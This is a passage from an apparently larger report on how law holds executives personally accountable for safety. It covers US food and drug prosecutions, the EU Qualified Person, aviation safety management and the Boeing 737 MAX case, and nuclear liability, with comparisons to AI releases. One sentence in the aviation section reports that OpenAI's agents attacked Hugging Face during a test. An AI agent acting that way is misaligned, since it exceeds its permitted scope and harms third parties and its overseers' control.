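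The DeCosters therefore went to jail for a crime that required no knowledge, while two executives who admitted an intent to mislead did not. The difference may reflect the size of the egg outbreak or just the judges, but it shows that the type of offence is a poor guide to the sentence. Sentences can also be far longer when prosecutors prove knowledge at trial. In 2015 a judge sentenced Stewart Parnell, who had run the Peanut Corporation of America, to 28 years in prison. His company had knowingly shipped contaminated peanut products and faked test results, and the resulting outbreak was linked to nine deaths. Much of the sentence came from fraud charges, which carry longer terms than charges under the food and drug act.

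### Is it fair to punish an executive who didn't know?

Defenders of the Park doctrine argue that it encourages executives to look for violations. If executives could be convicted only for violations they knew about, they would have a reason to avoid finding out, much as they do under Delaware's oversight duty. Under the Park doctrine, ignorance is no defence, so they do better to ask. Venable (2017) reports that the government told the courts in the DeCoster case that the doctrine gives executives a "robust incentive" to look for unlawful activity instead of insulating themselves from it.

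Burger also argued that the duty, though demanding, is fair because executives choose to run businesses that affect public health. They have the authority and money to meet it, while customers can't inspect a warehouse or test a drug.

Critics reply that a criminal conviction condemns a person as well as creating an incentive. *The Crime of Doing Nothing* (2007), written by defence lawyers at WilmerHale, sums up the offence as "being in the wrong position at the wrong time". An article published by the Federalist Society (2012) notes that no-fault crimes are rare in American law. A practical objection, similar to Polinsky and Shavell's worry about wrong verdicts, is that some executives will take excessive precautions or refuse the job if reasonable care doesn't protect them.

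The critics are right that prison should require at least negligence. A negligence standard would already cover executives who avoid bad news, since a competent person in their position would have asked. It would have covered Park after the first letter, and probably the DeCosters. Strict liability adds only people who took reasonable care, and jailing them does little for public health.

The government's best defence of strict liability is that it avoids having to prove what a reasonable executive would have done years earlier in a huge company, which is difficult, especially when few records survive. But a legislature could get much of the same benefit from a negligence offence if it also required executives to keep records. Alternatively, it could keep strict liability and allow only fines. Neither change would make exclusion less severe, and exclusion can hurt an executive more than three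 months in jail.

### How often prosecutors use it

Prosecutors seldom used the doctrine against executives who knew nothing of the violation for most of the doctrine's history. Skadden (2018) describes cases as rare in the three decades after *Park*. Hogan Lovells' *Re-emergence of FDA Park Doctrine Prosecutions* reports that FDA commissioner Margaret Hamburg told Senator Charles Grassley in March 2010 that an internal committee had recommended more misdemeanour cases.

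In 2009 four executives of Synthes, a medical-device company, pleaded guilty over a bone cement that the company had promoted for an unapproved use. Three patients had died during surgery. Insurance Journal's *Healthcare Execs Facing ‘Responsible Corporate Officer’ Strict Liability* (2011) notes that the executives' guilty pleas did not include an admission that they had knowingly broken the law. In late 2011 they received prison terms of five to nine months.

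Prosecutors did not bring the predicted wave of cases against executives who were unaware of violations. The Food and Drug Law Institute's *The Responsible Corporate Officer Doctrine* (2018) reviewed ten years of individual prosecutions and found that the government had mainly pursued officers who allegedly knew of the violations. In a number of cases, it had charged or threatened a felony but obtained only a misdemeanour conviction after a plea deal or partial acquittal. *Holding Pharmaceutical and Medical Device Executives Accountable as Responsible Corporate Officers* (2022), a study in a medical journal, found that prosecutors had alleged complicity or personal involvement in all but three of the cases it examined. Most of the government's large settlements with drug and device companies over two decades had led to no individual liability for executives.

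Lawyers disagree about what counts as a Park case, so it is hard to measure how often prosecutors use the doctrine. Hogan Lovells' *White House Issues Executive Order Limiting Criminal Enforcement of Regulatory Offenses* says they have used it regularly over the past decade. Steven Johnson, in *United States v. Winslow*, counts even the Magellan prosecutions as relying on it, although the two top executives admitted intent. FDA Law Blog's *No Walk in the Park* (2022) adds that anyone who personally commits a violation is guilty of the misdemeanour even without the doctrine. Strictly speaking, prosecutors need it only for executives who did not take part.

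The best explanation of the pattern is that prosecutors use the doctrine as a fallback. When they suspect an executive knew of the violation but doubt they can prove it, they can offer a misdemeanour plea, which the executive can accept without confessing to fraud. In practice, executives who didn't know have had little to fear. This makes the doctrine fairer than it looks on paper, but it also gives executives less reason to investigate, because they can see whom prosecutors pursue.

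### What changed in 2025

In May 2025 President Trump signed *Executive Order 14294* (White House, 2025) against what he called overcriminalisation. The order declares strict liability offences "generally disfavored", directs agencies to consider civil penalties for them first, and calls for prosecutors to focus on people who allegedly knew that their conduct was unlawful.

The order didn't repeal the Park doctrine, which comes from a statute and Supreme Court decisions, and it may not fully apply to the doctrine. The order defines a criminal regulatory offence as a federal regulation that carries a criminal penalty, but Congress put the ban on adulterated food and drugs in a statute. The order also gives defendants no rights they could enforce in court. A future president could withdraw it, as President Biden did in 2021 with a similar order from the first Trump administration, according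 to Sidley's *Strict Liability in the Crosshairs* (2025).

Officials have nevertheless followed its direction. HHS (2026) lists 14 criminal offences in FDA regulations, seven of them strict liability, and says that criminal enforcement should prioritise intentional, knowing or wilful misconduct. The Department of Justice's *Criminal Regulatory Offenses* (2026) sets out factors for prosecutors to consider, including the defendant's awareness of the law and any specialised knowledge of the industry, which would count against most drug executives.

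Ropes & Gray expected the order to reduce criminal cases significantly if officials applied it as written. The Department of Justice has also dissolved its Consumer Protection Branch, which coordinated food and drug prosecutions, and moved the work to other units.

Prosecutors still charge individuals, however. Cooley's *DOJ Targets Failure to Report Adverse Events* (2026) describes charges against the chief regulatory officer of ExThera, a medical-device company. Cooley sees the charges as part of a shift from prosecuting chief executives to prosecuting the people directly responsible for the conduct. If that continues, the doctrine will matter less, because it was meant to hold accountable people who were not directly involved.

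### The European Union's Qualified Person

Under EU Directive 2001/83/EC, a named individual, called a Qualified Person, must sign off each batch of medicine before anyone takes it. A company that makes medicines or imports them from outside the EU needs an authorisation, and to keep it, the company must always have at least one Qualified Person available.

The directive normally requires a Qualified Person to have completed a university course of at least four years in pharmacy, medicine, chemistry, biology or a related subject, covering a prescribed list of topics. They also need at least two years' practical experience of testing medicines at an authorised manufacturer, though a longer degree can reduce this. A chief executive whose only degree is in business could not sign.

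Before a company can sell a batch of medicine made in the EU, the Qualified Person must make sure that the company manufactured and tested it according to the law and the product's marketing authorisation, the licence that specifies what the medicine contains and how to make it. The Qualified Person certifies the batch in a register, which the company must keep available to inspectors for at least five years. Most imported medicines must also be fully tested again inside the EU, unless the exporting country has a suitable agreement.

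The EU's guidance on good manufacturing practice lists more than 20 matters that the Qualified Person must ensure, from the source of the active ingredient to the results of audits. Nobody could handle them all alone, so the guidance allows trained colleagues to carry out most of them. The Qualified Person may rely on the company's quality system, but must have good reason to believe that it works. If tablets were kept overnight at the wrong temperature, somebody must investigate the effect before the Qualified Person can decide whether to certify the batch, which cannot leave the warehouse without a certificate.

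This gives the Qualified Person a veto, but they are still an employee or contractor of the company that wants to sell the batch. EU guidance requires the heads of production and quality control to be independent of each other, and Qualified Persons usually work on the quality side. The directive itself is less strict, allowing the holder of the authorisation to act as the Qualified Person if they have the right training. The directive does give some protection against pressure by requiring the company to notify the regulator before replacing its Qualified Person, or immediately if the change is unexpected.

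France gives the role more power. Its equivalent, the responsible pharmacist, must be one of the company's senior managers and must tell the national medicines regulator about any disagreement with management over public-health rules.

The directive leaves personal sanctions mostly to national governments. They must enforce the Qualified Person's duties through administrative measures or a professional code of conduct, and may suspend a Qualified Person as soon as proceedings begin. In France, the pharmacists' professional body can ban a member from practising. The United Kingdom kept the role after leaving the EU, and its regulator can forbid a company from using a Qualified Person who fails in their duties. National regulators and professional bodies handle these cases separately, so it's hard to say how often Qualified Persons lose the right to certify.

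American rules require a drug manufacturer to have a quality control unit, instead of a named professional, approve or reject each batch. The US relies more on the threat of punishing executives after a violation, and those executives can include the person who sets the budget and deadlines. In Europe, a chief executive who underfunds testing can leave the Qualified Person to refuse the batch or take the blame for releasing it.

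The European check applies to every batch, whether or not anyone is harmed. A Qualified Person who certifies carelessly leaves a signed record each time, so a regulator can act before an outbreak. But the Qualified Person can check only what the specification covers. If the approved recipe is dangerous, they can still properly certify every batch. This limit matters for whether the role could be applied to AI releases.

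## How does aviation name one accountable executive and still get errors reported?

Aviation regulators require an airline to name one executive who controls the money and staff its safety depends on. They also largely promise not to punish pilots, mechanics and controllers for honest mistakes they report. The two rules work together because the executive can't fix hazards that nobody reports. Neither rule makes the executive criminally liable for a crash. No court has convicted a senior Boeing executive over the two 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people. US prosecutors charged only one person, a technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him.

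### The executive who controls the money

Aviation's accountable executive can make the company spend more on safety, whereas the EU's Qualified Person can refuse to release a batch of medicine but can't make the company spend more on testing. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for air travel, covers safety management in *Annex 19 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2013). According to *Safety Accountabilities and Responsibilities*, a reference article on the annex, a company must identify an accountable executive who has ultimate responsibility "on behalf of the organisation" for its safety management system, which is its set of procedures for finding hazards, controlling them and checking that the controls work. ICAO's guidance calls for "a single, identifiable person", according to another reference article,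 *Accountable Manager*, so a committee can't fill the role.

ICAO's standards bind countries, which then write them into national law. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, did this for airlines in 2015 through Part 5 of its regulations. In 2024 it extended Part 5 to charter and air-tour operators and to aircraft manufacturers. Manufacturers that already held the relevant certificates have until 28 May 2027 to put a full system in place. Under the current text, in eCFR's *Safety Management Systems* (2015), the accountable executive must:

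- have final authority over the operations that the company's FAA certificate allows
- control the money those operations need
- control the staff they need
- keep ultimate responsibility for how safely the company performs them

A head of safety who has to ask someone else for a budget doesn't meet these conditions, so the accountable executive is usually the chief executive or president.

The executive has to develop and sign the company's safety policy. The policy must set safety objectives, commit the necessary resources, explain how staff should report hazards, and define what behaviour the company will discipline. Since 2024 it must also include a code of ethics that makes safety the highest priority for everyone, including officers. The executive also has to approve an emergency plan, review safety performance regularly, and order improvements where it falls short.

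Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a finance chief certifies facts about a period that has ended. The accountable executive in aviation instead signs a commitment about how the company will operate, and Part 5 does not require them to certify that an aircraft is safe.

Part 5 also requires the company to identify which levels of management may accept a safety risk. An engineer who finds a hazard can then look up who has the authority to accept the risk. OpenAI promised to clarify who could pause or end a test, but it did so only after its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

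### If the post is empty or powerless

European aviation rules call this executive the "accountable manager". The manager must be acceptable to the regulator and make sure the organisation has the resources it needs, according to *Considering the Accountable Manager’s Aviation Safety Management System (SMS) Responsibilities*, a guide by the training company Sofema Aviation Services. At an aircraft-maintenance company, the manager signs a statement that the company will follow its approved procedures. If the manager isn't the chief executive, the chief executive must sign too.

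EU rules for airlines treat the absence of an accountable manager as a "level 1 finding", the most serious category of violation, alongside fraud and refusing to let inspectors in. The regulator must then immediately prohibit or restrict the airline's activities, and it can suspend or revoke its certificate. If the airline has an accountable manager who lacks authority over the budget, the regulator can find a violation and set a deadline for fixing it.

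UK regulators approve top bankers in advance, but the FAA doesn't do this for accountable executives. It can demand evidence that a company's safety system meets Part 5, which the company breaches if its named executive doesn't control its money and staff. The FAA can seek a civil fine or, in a serious case, suspend or revoke the company's certificate. An airline can't fly without a certificate, so losing it is a far greater threat than any fine, though the FAA would hesitate to ground a major airline just because the named executive lacked that control.

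All of these sanctions fall on the company. The title of accountable executive assigns responsibility to the person who holds it but does not by itself create criminal liability. Part 5 contains no criminal offence, so a prosecutor would have to prove an offence under a separate law, such as the ban on lying to a federal agency. Part 5 also has no equivalent of the duty of responsibility that UK senior managers have.

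Naming the executive settles in advance who had the power to prevent a failure, which would be a large part of the government's case in a Park prosecution. However, the Park doctrine concerns food and drugs, and US aviation law has no general offence of failing to prevent an unsafe flight.

### Reporting your own mistake

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and nearly hit the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached pilots at TWA.

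The FAA responded with a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over in 1976 and still collects the reports. Airlines have since added their own programmes, and the EU has made reporting serious incidents compulsory.

| Programme | What it protects | Where protection stops |
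|---|---|---|
| NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System | NASA removes names before it shares a report. The FAA waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported within ten days | Accidents, crimes, deliberate violations, lack of competence, or another violation in the previous five years |
| Aviation Safety Action Programs, run by an airline with the FAA and usually a union | The FAA fixes the problem, for instance by retraining, instead of penalising the person who reported it | Crimes, drugs or alcohol, falsification, or intentional disregard for safety |
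| EU Regulation 376/2014 | Employers may not punish staff for what they report. Governments may not normally bring proceedings over accidental violations they learned of only from a report | Wilful misconduct, or severe disregard of an obvious risk. National criminal law still applies |

All three rest on a principle called just culture. Under the EU's definition, people aren't punished for actions that fit their training and experience, but the organisation does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. A mechanic who misreads a torque setting and reports it keeps their job, but could lose it for signing off an inspection they skipped.

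Just culture protects the person who reports a hazard, but not an executive who reads the report and does nothing. Part 5 requires the managers who run the safety system to report regularly to the executive, which makes it hard for the executive to avoid reading about the hazard. Manufacturers must also send the FAA a summary of their confidential reports every six months. Delaware's oversight duty, by contrast, gives companies an incentive to keep executives from seeing such reports.

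A signed policy doesn't guarantee that staff will trust it. Boeing set up a safety management system before the FAA required one. But in February 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress reported that some Boeing employees still hesitated to raise concerns because they feared retaliation. The panel also found a disconnect between senior managers and the rest of the company on safety culture.

### What prosecutions do to reporting

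Denmark is the clearest example of legal protection increasing error reports. In 2001 it gave confidentiality and protection from punishment to air-traffic controllers who reported mistakes. According to Peter Majgaard Nørbjerg, who worked for the Danish air-traffic control company, staff filed 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. Reports of aircraft getting too close together rose much less, to 40 or 50 a year, so most of the new reports concerned smaller problems that staff had previously left unreported.

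The Netherlands had the opposite experience. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines crew at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport abandoned a take-off because a truck was towing a Boeing 747 across the runway. Nobody was hurt, but Dutch prosecutors later charged three controllers. Sidney Dekker, who researches safety in high-risk industries, writes that incident reports from Dutch controllers then fell by about half.

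Both cases involve one small organisation before and after a single change, and other things may have changed too. A fall in reports could also mean fewer incidents, though that would hardly explain a sudden drop of half. The industry's main organisations are convinced that prosecution discourages reporting. In 2006 the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit funded largely by the industry, joined three other organisations in a resolution against prosecuting people over accidents, except in cases such as sabotage and wilful or especially serious misconduct. The organisations' members know the subject well but would also benefit from fewer prosecutions.

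The Danish and Dutch cases both involved front-line staff, who know about their own mistakes before anyone else does. A controller who fears prosecution can keep quiet, and the information is lost. An accountable executive mostly receives reports rather than writing them, so punishing the executive for ignoring a report need not frighten the person who sent it. An executive facing punishment might still press staff to report less, so the protection has to bind employers as well as prosecutors.

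Prosecutors sometimes charge both frontline staff and executives. After two aircraft collided at Milan's Linate airport in 2001, killing 118 people, an Italian court gave prison sentences to a controller and to the former chief executive of the air-traffic control agency. Appeal courts later changed several of the verdicts and sentences.

### The charge against Boeing

Boeing sold the 737 MAX as an update that pilots of older 737s could fly with little extra training. But Boeing had added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to work at much lower speeds. The FAA group that decided what training pilots needed did not know about this change and agreed to leave MCAS out of its report, so airlines' manuals and training left it out too.

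In October 2018 a faulty sensor caused MCAS to repeatedly push down the nose of a Lion Air plane in Indonesia until it crashed, killing 189 people. An Ethiopian Airlines plane crashed in much the same way in March 2019, killing 157.

In January 2021, prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States. They alleged that two employees had intentionally misled the FAA about the changes to MCAS, according to the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). The charge was about deceiving a regulator and did not accuse anyone of causing 346 deaths or designing an unsafe aircraft.

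| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 2021 | Boeing admits responsibility and agrees to pay $2.5bn. Prosecutors agree to drop the charge after three years if it behaves |
| May 2024 | The Department of Justice finds that Boeing broke the agreement by failing to run a proper anti-fraud programme |
| July 2024 | Boeing agrees to plead guilty |
| December 2024 | Judge Reed O'Connor rejects the plea deal |
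| May 2025 | Prosecutors agree not to prosecute, and Boeing agrees to pay or invest another $1.1bn |
| November 2025 | O'Connor dismisses the charge |
| March 2026 | The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejects the families' challenge |
| May 2026 | The Fifth Circuit declines to rehear the case |

Most of these dates come from the US Department of Justice's page *United States v. The Boeing Company*, and *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026) reports the last step. There is no sign that the families have since asked the Supreme Court to take the case.

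The headline sums overstate the punishment. Of the $2.5bn in the 2021 agreement, $1.77bn was compensation for airlines, $500m went to a fund for victims' relatives and $243.6m was the criminal fine, according to American Machinist, a trade magazine. Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) reports that the 2025 agreement added another $243.6m fine, plus $444.5m for the families and $455m for Boeing's own compliance, safety and quality programmes. A manufacturer with good safety programmes might have spent that $455m anyway. Boeing can also choose its own compliance consultant, according to Fortune (2025), and an independent monitor might have been stricter.

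O'Connor dismissed the charge reluctantly. He wrote that the deal did not hold Boeing accountable enough to keep passengers safe. Prosecutors had argued that a jury might acquit Boeing. O'Connor called that argument "unserious" because they already had a confession signed by Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer, according to The Texas Lawbook. But he concluded that a judge can't refuse a dismissal just because he disagrees with prosecutors about the public interest. The Fifth Circuit then held that it had no power to review that decision on its merits, and that prosecutors had consulted the families adequately before the 2025 deal.

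The families disagreed about the deal. Paul Cassell, a lawyer for those who objected, called the appeal ruling "badly flawed". Boeing's lawyer told the court that more than 60 other families supported the deal, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026).

Boeing has admitted more in civil court. *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (Finn, 2026) reports that Naoise Connolly Ryan, the first person named in the Fifth Circuit case, heard the company accept full responsibility for the Ethiopian crash in a public courtroom for the first time. Boeing had agreed in 2021 not to contest its liability to the victims' families, who gave up their claims to punitive damages in return. Juries in those cases therefore decide how much Boeing owes and do not need to decide which of its managers were at fault.

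### The pilot and the chief executive

Mark Forkner was Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX and dealt with the FAA group that set the training requirements. In November 2016, after MCAS behaved unexpectedly in a simulator, he wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Prosecutors charged him with fraud in October 2021, arguing that after the simulator session he had kept the truth from the FAA to save Boeing the cost of extra training.

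His lawyers replied that Boeing's engineers had never properly told him about the change to MCAS, and that the government had made him a scapegoat. He was the only person to stand trial, and in March 2022 the jury took less than two hours to acquit him of all four remaining charges. Boeing, however, had already admitted that its technical pilots deceived the FAA and accepted criminal responsibility for their conduct.

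Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive during both crashes, never faced a criminal charge. In September 2022 he paid $1m to settle a civil case brought by the SEC, without admitting or denying its findings. The SEC found that after the Lion Air crash he approved a press release that emphasised possible errors by the pilots and mechanics and described the 737 MAX as safe, although Boeing had already decided that MCAS was a safety problem and begun redesigning it. The SEC also found that after the second crash he told investors and reporters there had been no gap in how Boeing certified the system, although he knew of evidence to the contrary.

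As in John Stumpf's case, the SEC had to show only negligence, and it was protecting shareholders. Muilenburg had left Boeing with shares and pension benefits worth about $62m, so the settlement cost him less than 2% of that. He remains a defendant in an investors' lawsuit. An appeals court agreed in May 2026 to review whether those investors can sue as a class, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Wins Review of Investor Class Status in 737 Max Lawsuit* (2026). Insurers paid the directors' settlement in the separate shareholder case over safety oversight.

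### Why no senior executive was convicted

No senior Boeing manager was charged, mainly because prosecutors chose fraud, which requires proof that a particular person intended to deceive. The people who dealt with the FAA training group were technical pilots several levels below the chief executive. In 2021 prosecutors attributed the concealment to specific individuals and concluded that the misconduct was not pervasive across Boeing, according to PubKGroup, which publishes news for government contractors. They also stated that senior management had not facilitated it. After that statement, they would have struggled to charge a senior manager with the same fraud.

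This conclusion may have been too generous. Boeing's leaders had made minimal pilot training a selling point of the aircraft, and promised one large customer a discount of $1m per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training. That gave everyone below them a reason to play down MCAS. But setting a commercial target is not fraud, even if it makes fraud more likely.

No other federal crime fit the executives' conduct much better. Congress has never passed an equivalent of the Park doctrine for aircraft. States prosecute most manslaughter cases, and the passengers died in Indonesia and Ethiopia. Boeing also did not have to name an accountable executive when the FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017, because Part 5 did not cover manufacturers until 2024.

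Most of the remaining options for prosecuting executives have now expired. The agreements with Boeing did not protect individuals, but prosecutors generally have only five years to bring a federal fraud charge. For anything executives did before the second crash, that period ended by March 2024.

### The penalties Congress added

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which led the FAA to extend Part 5 to manufacturers. The Act also requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information, including details of any system that can move the flight controls without the pilot's command. A manufacturer that knowingly breaks this disclosure rule can be fined up to $1m per violation.

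Individuals who knowingly make a false statement to the FAA about such information can also face a civil fine. If they hold an airline transport pilot certificate, the highest grade of US pilot's licence, the FAA must revoke it. Losing it would be a severe penalty for a technical pilot like Forkner, but most chief executives don't hold one.

The FAA lets manufacturers' own employees do much of its certification work, and before the crashes some at Boeing had reported pressure from managers to approve designs quickly. A second provision of the 2020 law forbids supervisors to interfere with these employees, whether by threatening them or by giving them conflicting duties. Supervisors who do so can be fined personally, which brings personal liability a little closer to senior managers. However, the fines for individuals are far below the $1m maximum for companies, and neither provision creates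 a crime.

The FAA has already had a chance to use these powers. In September 2025 it proposed fining Boeing $3.1m for a series of safety violations, but the proposed fine was for the company alone. The FAA alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague with certification duties to approve a 737 MAX that the colleague did not think met the standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule.

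### France and Air France 447

France has gone further than the United States by prosecuting companies for the deaths themselves. Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the pitot tubes, which measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the confused pilots put the aircraft into a stall and did not recover.

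Investigating judges dropped the case in 2019, but an appeal court revived it. In April 2023 a trial court acquitted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter. The court found that the companies had been careless but saw "no indisputable link of causality" between their carelessness and the accident, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026).

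On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal reversed the acquittals and held Air France and Airbus "solely and entirely responsible", as AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026) reports. According to the aviation magazine Airways, the court called the crash a "foretold catastrophe" that the companies could have prevented by acting sooner on the known risks of icing and poor pilot training. The court fined each company the legal maximum of €225,000, or less than €1,000 per death.

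French law explains why companies stood trial and executives did not. Under a rule in force since 2000, an individual who contributed only indirectly to a death is guilty of manslaughter only if they deliberately broke a specific safety rule or exposed others to an especially serious risk that they could not have been unaware of. A company can be convicted for ordinary carelessness by the people who run it. An executive who decides when to replace a faulty sensor nearly always contributes indirectly, so prosecutors have a much easier case against the company.

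The EU's reporting rules did not prevent this prosecution and would not prevent one today, because they leave national criminal law in place. The convictions are not final. Both companies have said they will appeal to the Cour de cassation, France's highest criminal court, and Airbus (2026) argues that the judgment contradicts the investigating judges' 2019 conclusions.

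## Who answers personally for safety at a nuclear plant?

After a nuclear accident, the company that runs the plant pays the victims. Nuclear law in most countries is designed to protect everyone else from victims' claims, including the company's own managers. Individuals answer mainly to regulators and prosecutors, mostly for lying or knowingly breaking a rule. In Japan, a court ordered four former leaders of Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) to pay 13 trillion yen over the 2011 Fukushima disaster, but a higher court reversed the order in 2025. US nuclear executives may have more to fear from their peers than from legal action, because the industry grades its own plants and shows the grades at a meeting of chief executives.

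### Why the operator pays for everything

Under the two main nuclear liability treaties, the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, a plant's operator is liable to victims even if it was careful, and nobody else is liable to them. Lawyers call this channelling. If a valve fails because the supplier's chief engineer ignored a bad test result, the victims can claim only from the operator. Unless a contract provides otherwise, the operator can recover the money only from an individual who intended to cause the damage, so the engineer pays nothing.

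The United States gets a similar result through insurance. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, partly because manufacturers were unwilling to supply reactors if one accident could bankrupt them. Victims may sue a supplier or even a manager, but the operator's insurance pays. The American Nuclear Society's *The Price-Anderson Act* describes this insurance as "omnibus" because it protects anyone legally responsible for the damage, whatever their relationship to the operator.

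Each operator buys $500m of private insurance for each site. If the damage exceeds that amount, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $166m for each of its reactors. The society, whose members work in the nuclear field, puts the total at almost $16.1bn. Friedman's proposal that frontier AI developers should cover each other's unpaid damages works in much the same way.

Victims benefit because they know whom to claim from and that the money exists. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, insurers gave evacuated families cash for living expenses and later reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, according to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission fact sheet. The insurers paid without waiting for a court to decide who had caused the accident. The Energy Contractors Price-Anderson Group (2021) argues that compensation would be slower and less predictable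 without the Price-Anderson Act. The group's members are contractors whom the act protects, but the Three Mile Island payments support its claim about speed.

However, the act also caps what the industry has to pay. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that critics see it as an unjustified subsidy for nuclear power. In 2022 the Japanese court counted about $97bn in Fukushima costs, six times the American fund. Congress has promised only to consider what to do about damage above the cap. Shavell's example of a utility that risks more harm than it can pay for therefore still applies, although the whole industry now shares the cost.

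Channelling removes nearly all of a manager's risk of having to pay victims, but it does not protect managers from prosecutors, regulators, or shareholders who sue on the company's behalf.

### The rule against deliberate misconduct

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, adopted its deliberate misconduct rule in 1991. Until then it had mostly acted through the company that held the licence. The rule lets it act directly against employees, contractors and consultants, including senior executives. According to the text in the eCFR, a person may not:

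- engage in deliberate misconduct that causes the company to break an NRC requirement, or would have done so if nobody had detected it
- deliberately give the NRC or the company information that they know is incomplete or inaccurate in an important respect

A supervisor who signs off an inspection knowing that nobody carried it out breaks the rule, even if a colleague notices the same afternoon and the equipment turns out to be fine. But a chief executive who cuts the inspection budget breaks it only if they know the cut will cause a violation.

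The NRC later extended the rule to people who work for companies applying for licences and design approvals, as it explained in *Deliberate Misconduct by Unlicensed Persons*. A reactor designer can therefore break the rule years before construction.

The usual serious sanction is an order barring the person from any work that needs an NRC licence, often for one to five years. The order can take effect immediately, before any hearing, and it prevents a nuclear engineer from working at any nuclear plant in the country. The NRC seldom fines individuals. There appears to be no published count of its orders by the recipient's rank, but the best-known cases involve engineers and control-room staff.

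### When a director learns of a defect

Section 206 of the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 applies to individual directors and "responsible officers", meaning the president, vice-presidents and others with executive authority over the work. They must immediately notify the NRC if they obtain information reasonably indicating that a plant or component has a defect, or violates NRC rules, in a way that could create a substantial safety hazard. They are excused only if they know that the NRC already has adequate information.

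Companies that supply components have the same duty. Once staff discover a possible defect, the company normally has 60 days to evaluate it. If it finds a defect, it must inform a director or responsible officer within five working days, and the NRC must be notified within two days after that. These deadlines make it hard for engineers to keep a problem to themselves or for the company to keep its executives uninformed.

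Section 206 requires the company to report defects, and an executive who "knowingly and consciously" fails to notify can face a civil fine, which can now exceed $300,000 for each day of the violation. It does not punish an executive who reports a defect promptly, even if that executive approved the defective design. This makes the duty easy to obey, which is probably its main strength, but it also means that section 206 does little about the decisions that create defects.

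### Licences in the control room

The people who operate a reactor's controls need a personal licence from the NRC. They have to pass a written examination and an operating test, meet medical standards and keep up their training. Those who direct them need a senior operator's licence, which requires more knowledge. The NRC can suspend or revoke either licence.

The operator's licence gives its holder authority as well as personal liability. In an emergency, staff may depart from the plant's licence conditions if doing so is immediately necessary to protect the public, but at least one licensed senior operator must approve the departure. A chief executive doesn't need an operator's licence to run the company, but can't give that approval without one. As with the EU's Qualified Person, the law assigns a critical decision to a trained individual, while someone else decides how many such people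 to hire.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in 1987 after operators were found sleeping on duty. It proposed fining the company $1.25m and 33 operators between $500 and $1,000 each. It proposed no fines for executives, although it blamed management for tolerating the behaviour.

### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

In 2001 the NRC asked certain plants to check the tops of their reactor vessels for cracks by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait for a planned shutdown the following spring. It assured the NRC that earlier inspections had found no serious problem, and the agency let the reactor run until mid-February 2002.

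Workers then discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a football-sized hole through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining had kept the reactor's high-pressure water inside. Acid deposits had prevented proper inspections for years, and FirstEnergy's documents had concealed this.

The NRC fined FirstEnergy $5.45m, and in 2006 the company agreed to pay $28m to avoid prosecution. Prosecutors charged three individuals with concealing facts from the NRC and making false statements: Andrew Siemaszko, an engineer; David Geisen, an engineering manager; and Rodney Cook, a contractor. Juries convicted Siemaszko and Geisen and acquitted Cook. Both convicted men received probation and small fines. Prosecutors charged nobody above Geisen's level, even though keeping the reactor running was worth a great deal to the company.

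Geisen's case also revealed a gap in the deliberate misconduct rule. In January 2006, before his trial, the NRC banned him from licensed work for five years. One of the agency's own hearing boards lifted the ban in 2009, after more than three and a half years, because it was not persuaded that he had known the statements were false. The NRC's rule required actual knowledge, whereas the jury had been allowed to convict him for deliberately avoiding the truth.

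In response, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Deliberate Misconduct Rule and Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness* (2014) proposed extending the rule to deliberate ignorance. The current rule still depends on what the person knew, and the same wording appears in eCFR Part 53, the NRC's newer licensing rules. A manager who deliberately avoids finding out can therefore commit a federal crime without breaking the NRC's misconduct rule.

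### The chief executive who went to prison

Kevin Marsh, the chief executive of the South Carolina utility SCANA, is one of the few leaders of an American nuclear company to have gone to prison. SCANA was building two reactors at its V.C. Summer site. The project fell years behind schedule, and Marsh and others hid this from investors, regulators and the customers who were paying for the construction through their bills. SCANA abandoned the project in 2017, after it and its partner had spent about $9bn.

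Marsh pleaded guilty to fraud, and in 2021 a judge sentenced him to two years. His deputy, Stephen Byrne, received 15 months.

Neither reactor ever ran, so the project never exposed the public to radiation. The deception at Davis-Besse concerned a reactor that was close to a serious accident, yet nobody there went to prison. As in the Boeing and Wells Fargo cases, the law applied most clearly to misleading statements. Marsh had also made the statements himself, so prosecutors had fewer layers of management to work through.

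### What TEPCO's leaders heard in 2008

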